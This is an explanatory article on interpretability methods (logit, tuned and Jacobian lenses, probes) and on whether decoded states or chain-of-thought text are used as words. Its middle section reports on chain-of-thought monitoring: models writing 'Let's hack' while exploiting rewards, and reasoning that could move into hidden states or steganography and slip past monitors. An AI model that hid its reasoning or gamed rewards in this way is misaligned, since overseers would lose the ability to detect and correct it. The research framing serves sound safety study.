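# Whether model states that decode into words are used as words

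## Tokens, hidden states and reasoning text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Between input and output, the model works only with lists of numbers. Researchers have built tools that turn these lists back into words so that people can follow the computation. Many recent models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People can read both kinds of text, but it is harder to tell whether the model itself uses the words for what they mean.

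### From text to numbers and back

A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains. A model's full set of tokens is its vocabulary. GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "30" and "300" are separate entries in that list, but nothing in it indicates that the second is ten times the first, so a model has to learn anything it knows about quantities.

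The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It first looks up the embedding of every token in the input, so ten tokens give ten lists. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The hidden state at a given token position and layer is the list at that position after that layer.

Layers change a hidden state by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how this works in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has two parts. The attention part gives a weight to the hidden state at the present position and at every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the present state. The feed-forward part works on a single position: it compares the state with a large set of learned patterns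 and, for each pattern that matches, adds a learned list of numbers in proportion to the match. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, which in slightly simpler notation reads

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ are what attention and the feed-forward part contribute. (Papers often call this running sum the residual stream.) The list keeps the same length all the way up. In the smallest GPT-2 it has 768 numbers. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) takes apart has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Attention only reaches backwards in the text, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the entire input, and the model predicts the next token from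 there.

To get from numbers back to tokens, the model uses its unembedding matrix. This is a table with one list of numbers per vocabulary token, each list as long as the hidden state. The model multiplies the final hidden state with a token's list, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is that token's score, or logit, and it is high when the state lines up well with the token's list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

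$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer, $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalisation step that brings the state to a standard scale, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, "30", "40" and "70", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

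An intermediate hidden state has the same length as the final one, so a researcher can also multiply it by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens score highest. This method, called vocabulary projection, is the simplest way to decode a hidden state into words. An ordinary model never does this to its own intermediate states. Its later layers use the numbers directly, so the words exist only in the researcher's calculation.

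A second reason for some caution about such words is that the hidden state at a position contributes to more than the prediction of the next token. Later positions also read from it through attention, so it may contain information that the model uses ten or a hundred tokens later and that has little to do with the next word. A list of top-scoring tokens may not show this information.

### The written token as input

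Once the model has the probabilities, it picks a token, usually by sampling, and appends it to the text. The new token's embedding then enters the first layer, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token.

This loop discards a lot of information. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Earlier hidden states remain available through attention, but a layer can only read states that the layer directly below it produced. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down. In a model with 32 layers, a computation that needs 100 steps, each depending on the one before, does not fit into a single pass up through the layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token and takes that token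 as input.

### Chain of thought, and why developers read it

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working that a person jots down during a hard math problem. At first, users got chains of thought by asking a chat model to "think step by step". Today's reasoning models produce them without being asked because developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to well-rewarded answers.

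The case for reading a model's reasoning comes mainly from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Part of that case is the difference between prompted and trained reasoning. When a chat model reasons on request, it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as in the rest of its output. A reasoning model is usually rewarded only for its final answer, so its chain of thought can contain things that training would penalise in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. An automated monitor, usually another language model, can read the chain, flag such passages, and block the action or pass it to a person.

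Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the relevant reasoning to appear in the text. The first is necessity. Information cannot travel down through the layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, which serve as the model's working memory. If the most dangerous acts, such as a carefully planned sabotage, take that much reasoning, the model has to do some of it in writing. The second is models' propensity to think out loud even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reason is weaker, because the habit can change with training or when a model learns that someone is watching.

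The necessity argument is strong, but it shows only that the tokens carry information the model needs, not that this information is what an English speaker would take from them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use its tokens with entirely different meanings. They think current models don't do this because they learned language from an enormous amount of human writing and so tend to use words in their chains of thought roughly as people do. Whether training has this result needs to be checked for each model.

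Monitoring a model's chain of thought is already useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting it examined, monitors that read the chain of thought caught substantially more than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses such monitoring on its frontier models and on agents inside the company. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that it is now typical to have one frontier AI agent review the actions and reasoning text of another.

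A chain of thought may omit relevant information, which researchers call a failure of faithfulness, or present it in a form that the reader cannot understand, a failure of legibility. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) questions whether either faithfulness or legibility can be assumed, because English may not be able to convey every nuance of a neural network's decision, and nothing specific forces the written account to match the real process. In Guan and colleagues' view, the text doesn't have to be complete to help catch misbehaviour; it only has to let a monitor predict what it needs to predict. For example, if a model doing long multiplication leaves out the fact that 2 × 2 = 4, its chain of thought is strictly incomplete, but a monitor that also knows this fact can still follow it.

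Almost everyone who recommends chain-of-thought monitoring also calls it fragile. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", since a model might learn to write presentable reasoning while doing its actual reasoning elsewhere. Scale may have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In 2025 OpenAI saw no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it then used. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase their control over what their chains of thought contain.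 Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but from the two together OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way.

### Reasoning without written tokens

Some models can reason without writing out each step. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the hidden state from its final layer back in as its next input. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares this with ordinary generation, where the next input is $E(x_{t+1})$, the embedding of the token the model has just chosen. In latent reasoning, that embedding is replaced by $h_t$, the hidden state itself or a transformed version of it. A hidden state used this way is called a latent token. After a number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer. The best-known example is Coconut (short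 for "chain of continuous thought"), which a team at Meta built from GPT-2.

Latent tokens carry information from the top of the layer stack back to the bottom without going through the vocabulary. This removes the limit of 16 bits per step, but it also removes the text that a monitor would have read, so anyone who wants to follow latent reasoning has to decode the hidden states. Recurrent depth, which Hashim discusses in connection with reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is a partial step in the same direction. It runs a model through some of its layers several times before the model writes a token.

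### A state that decodes to "30"

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give an example from a version of GPT-2 trained with the Coconut method. The problem asks how long Carmen plays over a weekend if she solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The intermediate steps are 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40, which add up to 70. The model correctly answers 70 after a few latent tokens. When these tokens are projected onto the vocabulary, the top result is "30" for one, "40" for a later one, and "70" for one later still.

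The model may have computed 30, stored it in that hidden state, and retrieved it to add 40. If so, replacing the state with one that represents 50, while changing nothing else, should change the answer from 70 to 90.

The decoded word is only the best match among some 50,000 tokens for a list of 768 numbers, and the model may go on to use something else in that list. In the projection, "-20" and "20" rank just below "30", and "300" is tenth. This ranking could reflect a rough magnitude, digits stored separately, or noise, and we can't determine which from the ranking alone. The later steps might equally depend on a marker that the first product is finished, or on the operands 10 and 3 with the multiplication still to be done. Projection would show "30" in each of these cases as long as the state happened to match that token best.

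Alternatively, the model might use nothing in the state. It can attend to the question throughout, so it could work out 70 directly from the words of the problem. The state would then contain a correct intermediate result that no later step uses.

The same doubts apply to a model that writes "10 × 3 = 30" in plain text, even though the token "30" is then fed back in as input. The model may have reached its answer before it wrote the line. It may benefit from having extra tokens, whatever they are, or from a feature of the wording that readers overlook. The deliberate use of such features to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography. Strictly, a state or a text is used as words only when the meaning of the words accounts for its whole effect on the model. Mixed cases are likely. For example, a model could add the 30 to another number and also use information that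 no reader would find in it.

This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether Carmen's total is right. It matters to a developer who wants to correct the model by editing the "30", since the edit will do nothing if the model doesn't use that state, and may have unexpected effects if the model uses it for another purpose. It matters more to those who rely on readable states or readable reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Present oversight techniques work partly because models reason in text and have interpretable internal representations, but AISI says these properties may not last as developers build new systems. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look harmless while harmful reasoning takes place in the hidden states.

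Words that the model does not use can still be informative. An unused "30" may accompany a correct method often enough for a monitor to make good predictions from it. But further training could break this correlation, and a monitor that reads only the words would not detect the change. If the model's computation depends on the words, its behaviour cannot easily change unless they change too.

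## Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary: the logit lens and the tuned lens

Vocabulary projection became a research tool in 2020, when a pseudonymous blogger applied it to every layer of GPT-2. The post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), named the method the logit lens. Most later tools that turn a hidden state into single words are corrections of it. The formula is the model's own output step, with an intermediate state in place of the final one:

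$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the probability distribution over the vocabulary that the lens gives for layer $\ell$. The method needs no training, only access to the model's weights.

The formula leaves something out, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make explicit. The final hidden state equals the intermediate one plus everything that the remaining layers add to it, so the model's real output is

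$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k+f_k)\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero. It computes what the model would output if every later layer contributed nothing.

### What the logit lens showed on GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top token in the earlier layers was "oreceptor". Later layers moved to "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" for a while and then a comma, although the actual text continues with "billion". The comma was also GPT-2's final choice, so the lens was tracking the model's prediction rather than the right answer.

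The decoded tokens generally approached the model's output gradually from layer to layer. The lowest layers often decoded to nonsense, the next ones to words of roughly the right part of speech or register, and the middle layers to reasonable guesses that the upper layers refined. The input token almost never ranked first, even after the first layer.

The logit lens could easily have failed. A model could rotate its hidden state at every layer without losing information, and the unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish everywhere except at the top. According to nostalgebraist, the coordinates stay the same unless changing them is useful, because each layer only adds to the state, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues later found evidence for this explanation in Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open research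 models. They deleted its 32 layers one at a time, and only the loss of the first did serious damage. This implies that the other layers must leave the state in a form that the layer after next can still use.

One of the GPT-2 examples also shows the limits of the lens. The prompt mentions "plasma", explains one sense of the word, and then repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" without its last word. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word rises to the top of the projection only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word before then, since it could copy it. nostalgebraist concluded that the lens shows only part of what a state contains.

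### Failures on other models

The logit lens worked much less well on several models released after GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had earlier partly fixed the method by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation.

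To say how far a reading is from the model's output, one needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model's final output gives "30", "40" and "70" probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, and a lens swaps the first two probabilities, the divergence is about 0.6 bits. Two to the power of the divergence is the geometric average of the factor by which $q$ underestimates the probability of tokens drawn from $p$. This factor is about 1.5 for 0.6 bits and 16 for 4 bits.

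Belrose and colleagues used this measure to look for bias. They averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large amount of text, once for the model's output and once for the lens, and compared the two averages. A lens could get every prediction wrong and still pass this test if its errors cancelled out. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

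A bias that large makes it hard to interpret the sequence of decoded words as the model revising its prediction. If the lens always underrates certain tokens in the middle layers, their later rise is predictable without seeing the input, so it is not evidence of how the model processed that input.

One problem is that the omitted sum may not be zero on average. If the later layers add roughly the same list of numbers whatever the input, the model can come to depend on that constant, which the logit lens leaves out. The way the hidden state represents information also changes from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in the hidden state vary together at different layers and found that the patterns were less alike the further apart the layers were. In Pythia 12B, two numbers with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the state from there on. The unembedding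 matrix is suited to the statistics of the final layer, so it can decode an earlier state incorrectly even when the state contains useful information in that layer's format.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with one learned map per layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The list $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of what the later layers would have added. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. Together they form an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant), which Belrose and colleagues call a translator.

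The language model's weights stay fixed during training. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens initially equals the logit lens. The model then processes ordinary text. At every position, the training procedure computes the lens's distribution from the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and measures its KL divergence from the full model's distribution. It adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce this divergence over 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

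Two choices limit what the tuned lens can learn on its own. It is trained to match the model's output rather than the word that actually comes next in the text, so training doesn't reward it for using information the model lacks. It also reuses the model's unembedding matrix instead of learning a new one for each layer. For the smallest GPT-2, a translator has about 590,000 parameters, while each new unembedding matrix would have nearly 39 million.

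Belrose and colleagues evaluated the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They measured its uncertainty using perplexity, where a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens consistently had much lower perplexity than the logit lens. It also had much lower bias, and its predictions generally improved with each layer. It produced sensible readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model made from it. Its divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

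The method also works outside transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same improvement in perplexity on Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that carry a compressed memory forward instead of attending to all earlier positions. In Mamba, the lowest layers decoded to the input token. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a state that has barely changed since it entered the model decodes to the token it came from. The lens output at these layers therefore reflects the shared matrix and has little to do with a prediction.

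Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens could detect manipulated prompts. They took multiple-choice prompts, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and checked whether the layer-by-layer predictions looked abnormal. Detection was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks, and usually better than with the logit lens. But a simple statistical measure of how unusual the middle-layer state was did about as well without decoding the state into words, so the decoding added little for this purpose. The tuned lens did better than this measure on one task and worse on two.

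### Do the lens's directions matter to the model?

Low perplexity shows that a good prediction can be extracted from a hidden state, but not that the lens relies on the same features as the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a causal test.

They first had to find out what the lens depends on. A direction in a hidden state is a weighted combination of its numbers, and each state has a value along it. To erase a direction, they set this value to its average over the dataset, so that it no longer varied with the input. They then searched for the direction whose erasure changed the tuned lens's output the most, measured by KL divergence. Next they looked for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. This procedure, which they call causal basis extraction, uses only the lens and not the model's later layers.

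They then erased the same directions from the model's hidden states, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, ranking the directions by their influence on the model gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their influence on the lens, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. No direction had a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model. But the model was also sensitive to directions that hardly affected the lens, since erasing any of them changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

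A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether an edit that makes the lens favour a word, such as "dog", also makes the model favour it. At each layer, Belrose and colleagues took the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced the state's values along them with values from an unrelated text. The resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's outputs were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

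These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on accidental correlations that have no effect on the model. They are weaker evidence that later layers compute with what the lens reads. Each layer adds to the state, so a direction can pass unchanged from layer 18 to the unembedding matrix and affect the output there without any later layer having used it. Some of the agreement therefore results from the architecture, particularly in a model with only 24 layers. Because the test erases directions rather than writing other values into them, it also doesn't show that a state that decodes to "30" functions as thirty in a later addition. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, treats a high logit-lens score as evidence about what a state represents and uses separate interventions to find out whether the model needs it.

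### What the training target rewards

The tuned lens learns to predict only the next token, although later positions also read from the hidden state. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before it has any indication of which fact will be relevant. The next word is very unlikely to be "basketball", so a lens can predict the next word well without displaying "basketball".

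The opposite error occurs when the lens can predict the answer early. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of their prompts, a two-step question, the unstated middle step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, no lens gives a meaningful reading in roughly the first third. Between layers 38 and 58, the logit lens yields fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while the tuned lens already gives "red". Above layer 58, the logit lens gives "Mars" and then "red", agreeing with the tuned lens in the last few layers. The tuned lens stays at "red" throughout, with "Mars" lower on its list, if it appears at all.

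The tuned lens performs better here by its training objective, because its output matches the model's final output much earlier. But the older, cruder logit lens is better for finding the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens recovered fewer intermediate concepts than the logit lens on six sets of prompts for which they knew these concepts in advance. It recovered almost none on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

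The same issue affects conclusions drawn from early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with 33 percent of final predictions. Later layers changed about 80 percent of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them in context.

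The frequent tokens could also come from how the lens is trained. If a state carries little information about the next word, the lens minimises its KL divergence by outputting overall word frequencies, which it can do with the constant $b_\ell$ alone. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. The matrix $A_\ell$ was close to the identity there, and once they removed the constant, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. Its advantage at those depths therefore came from a term that is the same for every input. In that case, the frequent tokens come from the lens and are not evidence that the model is guessing.

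Sonnet 4.5 is a different model, and Gupta and colleagues did run checks on the lens to rule out such an artefact, but their best independent evidence concerns deeper layers. While Pythia answered a question with the options A to D, they replaced its hidden state with one from a task whose answers are "positive" and "negative". When they replaced the state in an early layer, Pythia still answered with a letter, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens had put the transition at about the same layers. This supports the lens's readings of how a model settles on a set of options, but it doesn't show what the first layer is doing.

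Outside its original setting, the tuned lens has sometimes made readings less interpretable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a restricted version that can rescale and shift each number in the state but not mix them, and top-ten readings became slightly less readable on most of the six models. *LatentLens* (2026) looked at hidden states at image positions in models that accept images. Training a tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points on one model and lowered it on three others. On one of those three, it raised the share in the early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. The study's own method did far better than either lens.

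### The Jacobian lens and other successors

The main successor for reading single words out of text models is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It replaces the fitted map with a measured one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much a small change in each number in the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change each number in the final state at position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over 1,000 text samples, all positions $t$, and all positions $t' \ge t$. A word therefore ranks high if the state tends to make the model produce it now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

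On the "Mars" prompt, the Jacobian lens gives "color" in the layers where the logit lens yields fragments, and then "Mars" and "red". On all six prompt sets, it recovered more of the known intermediate concepts than the other two lenses did, and its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on four. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding direction of either older lens. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Evidently, the directions that matter most for the intermediate steps differ from those that best predict the output.

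Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens's objective as correlational and their own as causal, but the mathematical difference is smaller than those labels suggest. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average derivative of a function of the state would equal the slope of the best straight-line fit to it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result like this to connect the Jacobian lens to the optimal linear readout, though the two deviate where the states are not normally distributed or the layers are not linear. The choice of target also seems to matter a good deal. According to the outside review, variants of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present position were only mildly better than the logit lens on the benchmarks, and most of the gain came from including later positions.

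According to the review, the lens is also likely to miss concepts and produce false positives, because an average over unrelated texts is a crude estimate and many concepts don't correspond to a single token. A commenter on the review used the lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript, but the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand. Another post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the method didn't work on GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens was first used. Work on extensions has continued through the autumn. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds filters to the Jacobian lens to look for hidden triggers in fine-tuned models, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a Concept Lens that can also name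 concepts that span several tokens.

Any fitted lens depends on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) showed on two models that the choice of corpus can change which tokens a lens predicts. A lens that decodes a model's middle layers into English words may do so partly because of the corpus, so the English words alone don't establish that the model computes in English. As a remedy, the paper proposes breaking the unembedding matrix down into features that many tokens share, and reporting how much each feature contributes to a token's score and how much of the score stays unexplained. A reader can then check whether "30" ranks high because of something specific to that number or because of a feature it shares with "20" and "300".

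## Present, used, and used as words

Belrose and colleagues' erasure test showed that the directions that influence the tuned lens's readings also influence the model's output. This is stronger than showing that a tool can decode a word from a hidden state, but weaker than showing that the model uses the word for its meaning. These three claims are easy to confuse, so each needs its own definition.

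### Three definitions

Let $H$ be a hidden state, $Y$ the model's output, and $D$ a decoder, meaning any procedure that turns the state into words or labels.

- A piece of information is present in $H$ if some decoder $D$ recovers it from $H$.
- It is used if an intervention that changes this information in $H$ also changes $Y$.
- $H$ is used as words if the decoded words $D(H)$ screen off everything else in the state, so that

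$$I(Y; H \mid D(H)) \approx 0$$

$I(Y;H)$ is the mutual information between the output and the state, which is the number of bits by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the output. The bar stands for "given". The expression is therefore the number of bits that the full list of numbers still adds for someone who has already read the decoded words. Since the decoder works from the state alone, the total splits exactly in two:

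$$I(Y;H) = I(Y;D(H)) + I(Y;H\mid D(H))$$

The words account for only the first term on the right. Suppose a state decodes to "30" or "40" equally often and also contains a yes-or-no marker that the words don't show. If each of the four combinations leads to a different answer, the state gives two bits about the answer, and the words account for one. If later layers ignore the marker, the remainder is zero, even though the marker is still present. If they use it in one problem out of ten, the remainder averages a tenth of a bit. The property is therefore a matter of degree, with the words covering 50, 100 and about 91 percent of the state's influence in these three cases.

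This quantity measures use only if the output comes from interventions. In ordinary runs the question determines both the state and the answer, so the two share information even if no later layer uses the state. An unused "30" in the crossword problem would still appear alongside the answer 70. An intervention instead holds the question fixed, inserts states from other runs, and records the model's output. Estimating the full quantity is impractical for a state of 768 numbers, but an easy rough check is to swap two states that decode to the same words and see whether the output changes.

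A remainder near zero is necessary but not sufficient. A decoder that printed all 768 numbers would leave nothing out, so $D$ has to be limited to words a reader would understand in the ordinary way. The effect also has to be the one the word's meaning predicts, because if the model treated "30" as a code for "stop adding", the word would account for the whole effect, but not through its meaning.

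For written reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured a similar split. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and looked at chains of thought that don't mention it. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains the model writes for each, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

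$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect bypasses the text, and the indirect effect passes through it. Both are averages over many questions. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect generally dominated when a metadata tag gave the answer away, while the indirect effect generally dominated when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in the examples.

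The chain can therefore pass on a hint without mentioning it, but that doesn't make it a code. An open argument for the hinted answer can work entirely through its meaning while omitting why the model took that side. The measurement can't distinguish such an argument from a hidden signal because it replaces the whole text at once. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning is a more direct test.

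### Present but not used

Much of the evidence that a model can contain information without using it predates today's chat models and concerns grammar. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as "noun" or "verb" from a hidden state, and often took high accuracy as a sign that the model represented the property. But a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes do this.

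They worked with ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model, and with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

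A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on the tags to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging than probes on its second, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective.

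Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent, but it leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, because its prompting probe reached 74 percent on random tags even though other tests in the study had indicated that it was the most selective probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes judging probes by how compactly they let one encode the labels, which requires less tuning of the probe.

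Researchers still use control tasks, now tailored to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a chain of thought will work when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. Among tools that decode states into words, the logit lens cannot memorise anything because it has no trained parts, but a trained decoder can, and the more flexible it is, the more it needs such a control.

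Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the information in its states by deleting some of it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict the word from the altered state.

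A probe was 85 percent accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, against 59 percent for guessing. Deleting this information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech reduced it from 94.1 to 12.3 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much deleting the property reduced word prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues caution that the model may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the point where they deleted the information.

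The large drop is hard to interpret, because removing parts of speech took 585 directions out of a state of 768 numbers, and deleting as many random directions reduced accuracy to 56.5 percent. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per category, which is the difference between that category's average state and the average of the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could read about the categories, and distorts the rest of the state less than the original method did. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each deletion, compared with 94.1 percent before any deletion.

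| Removal method | Parts of speech deleted | Same number of random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Repeated probes, rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 |

In the rerun, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion, so the original method could not support a conclusion about parts of speech. The gentler methods could, because they lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points where random deletion barely lowered it, and giving the model the correct labels back restored its accuracy. BERT does use parts of speech, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

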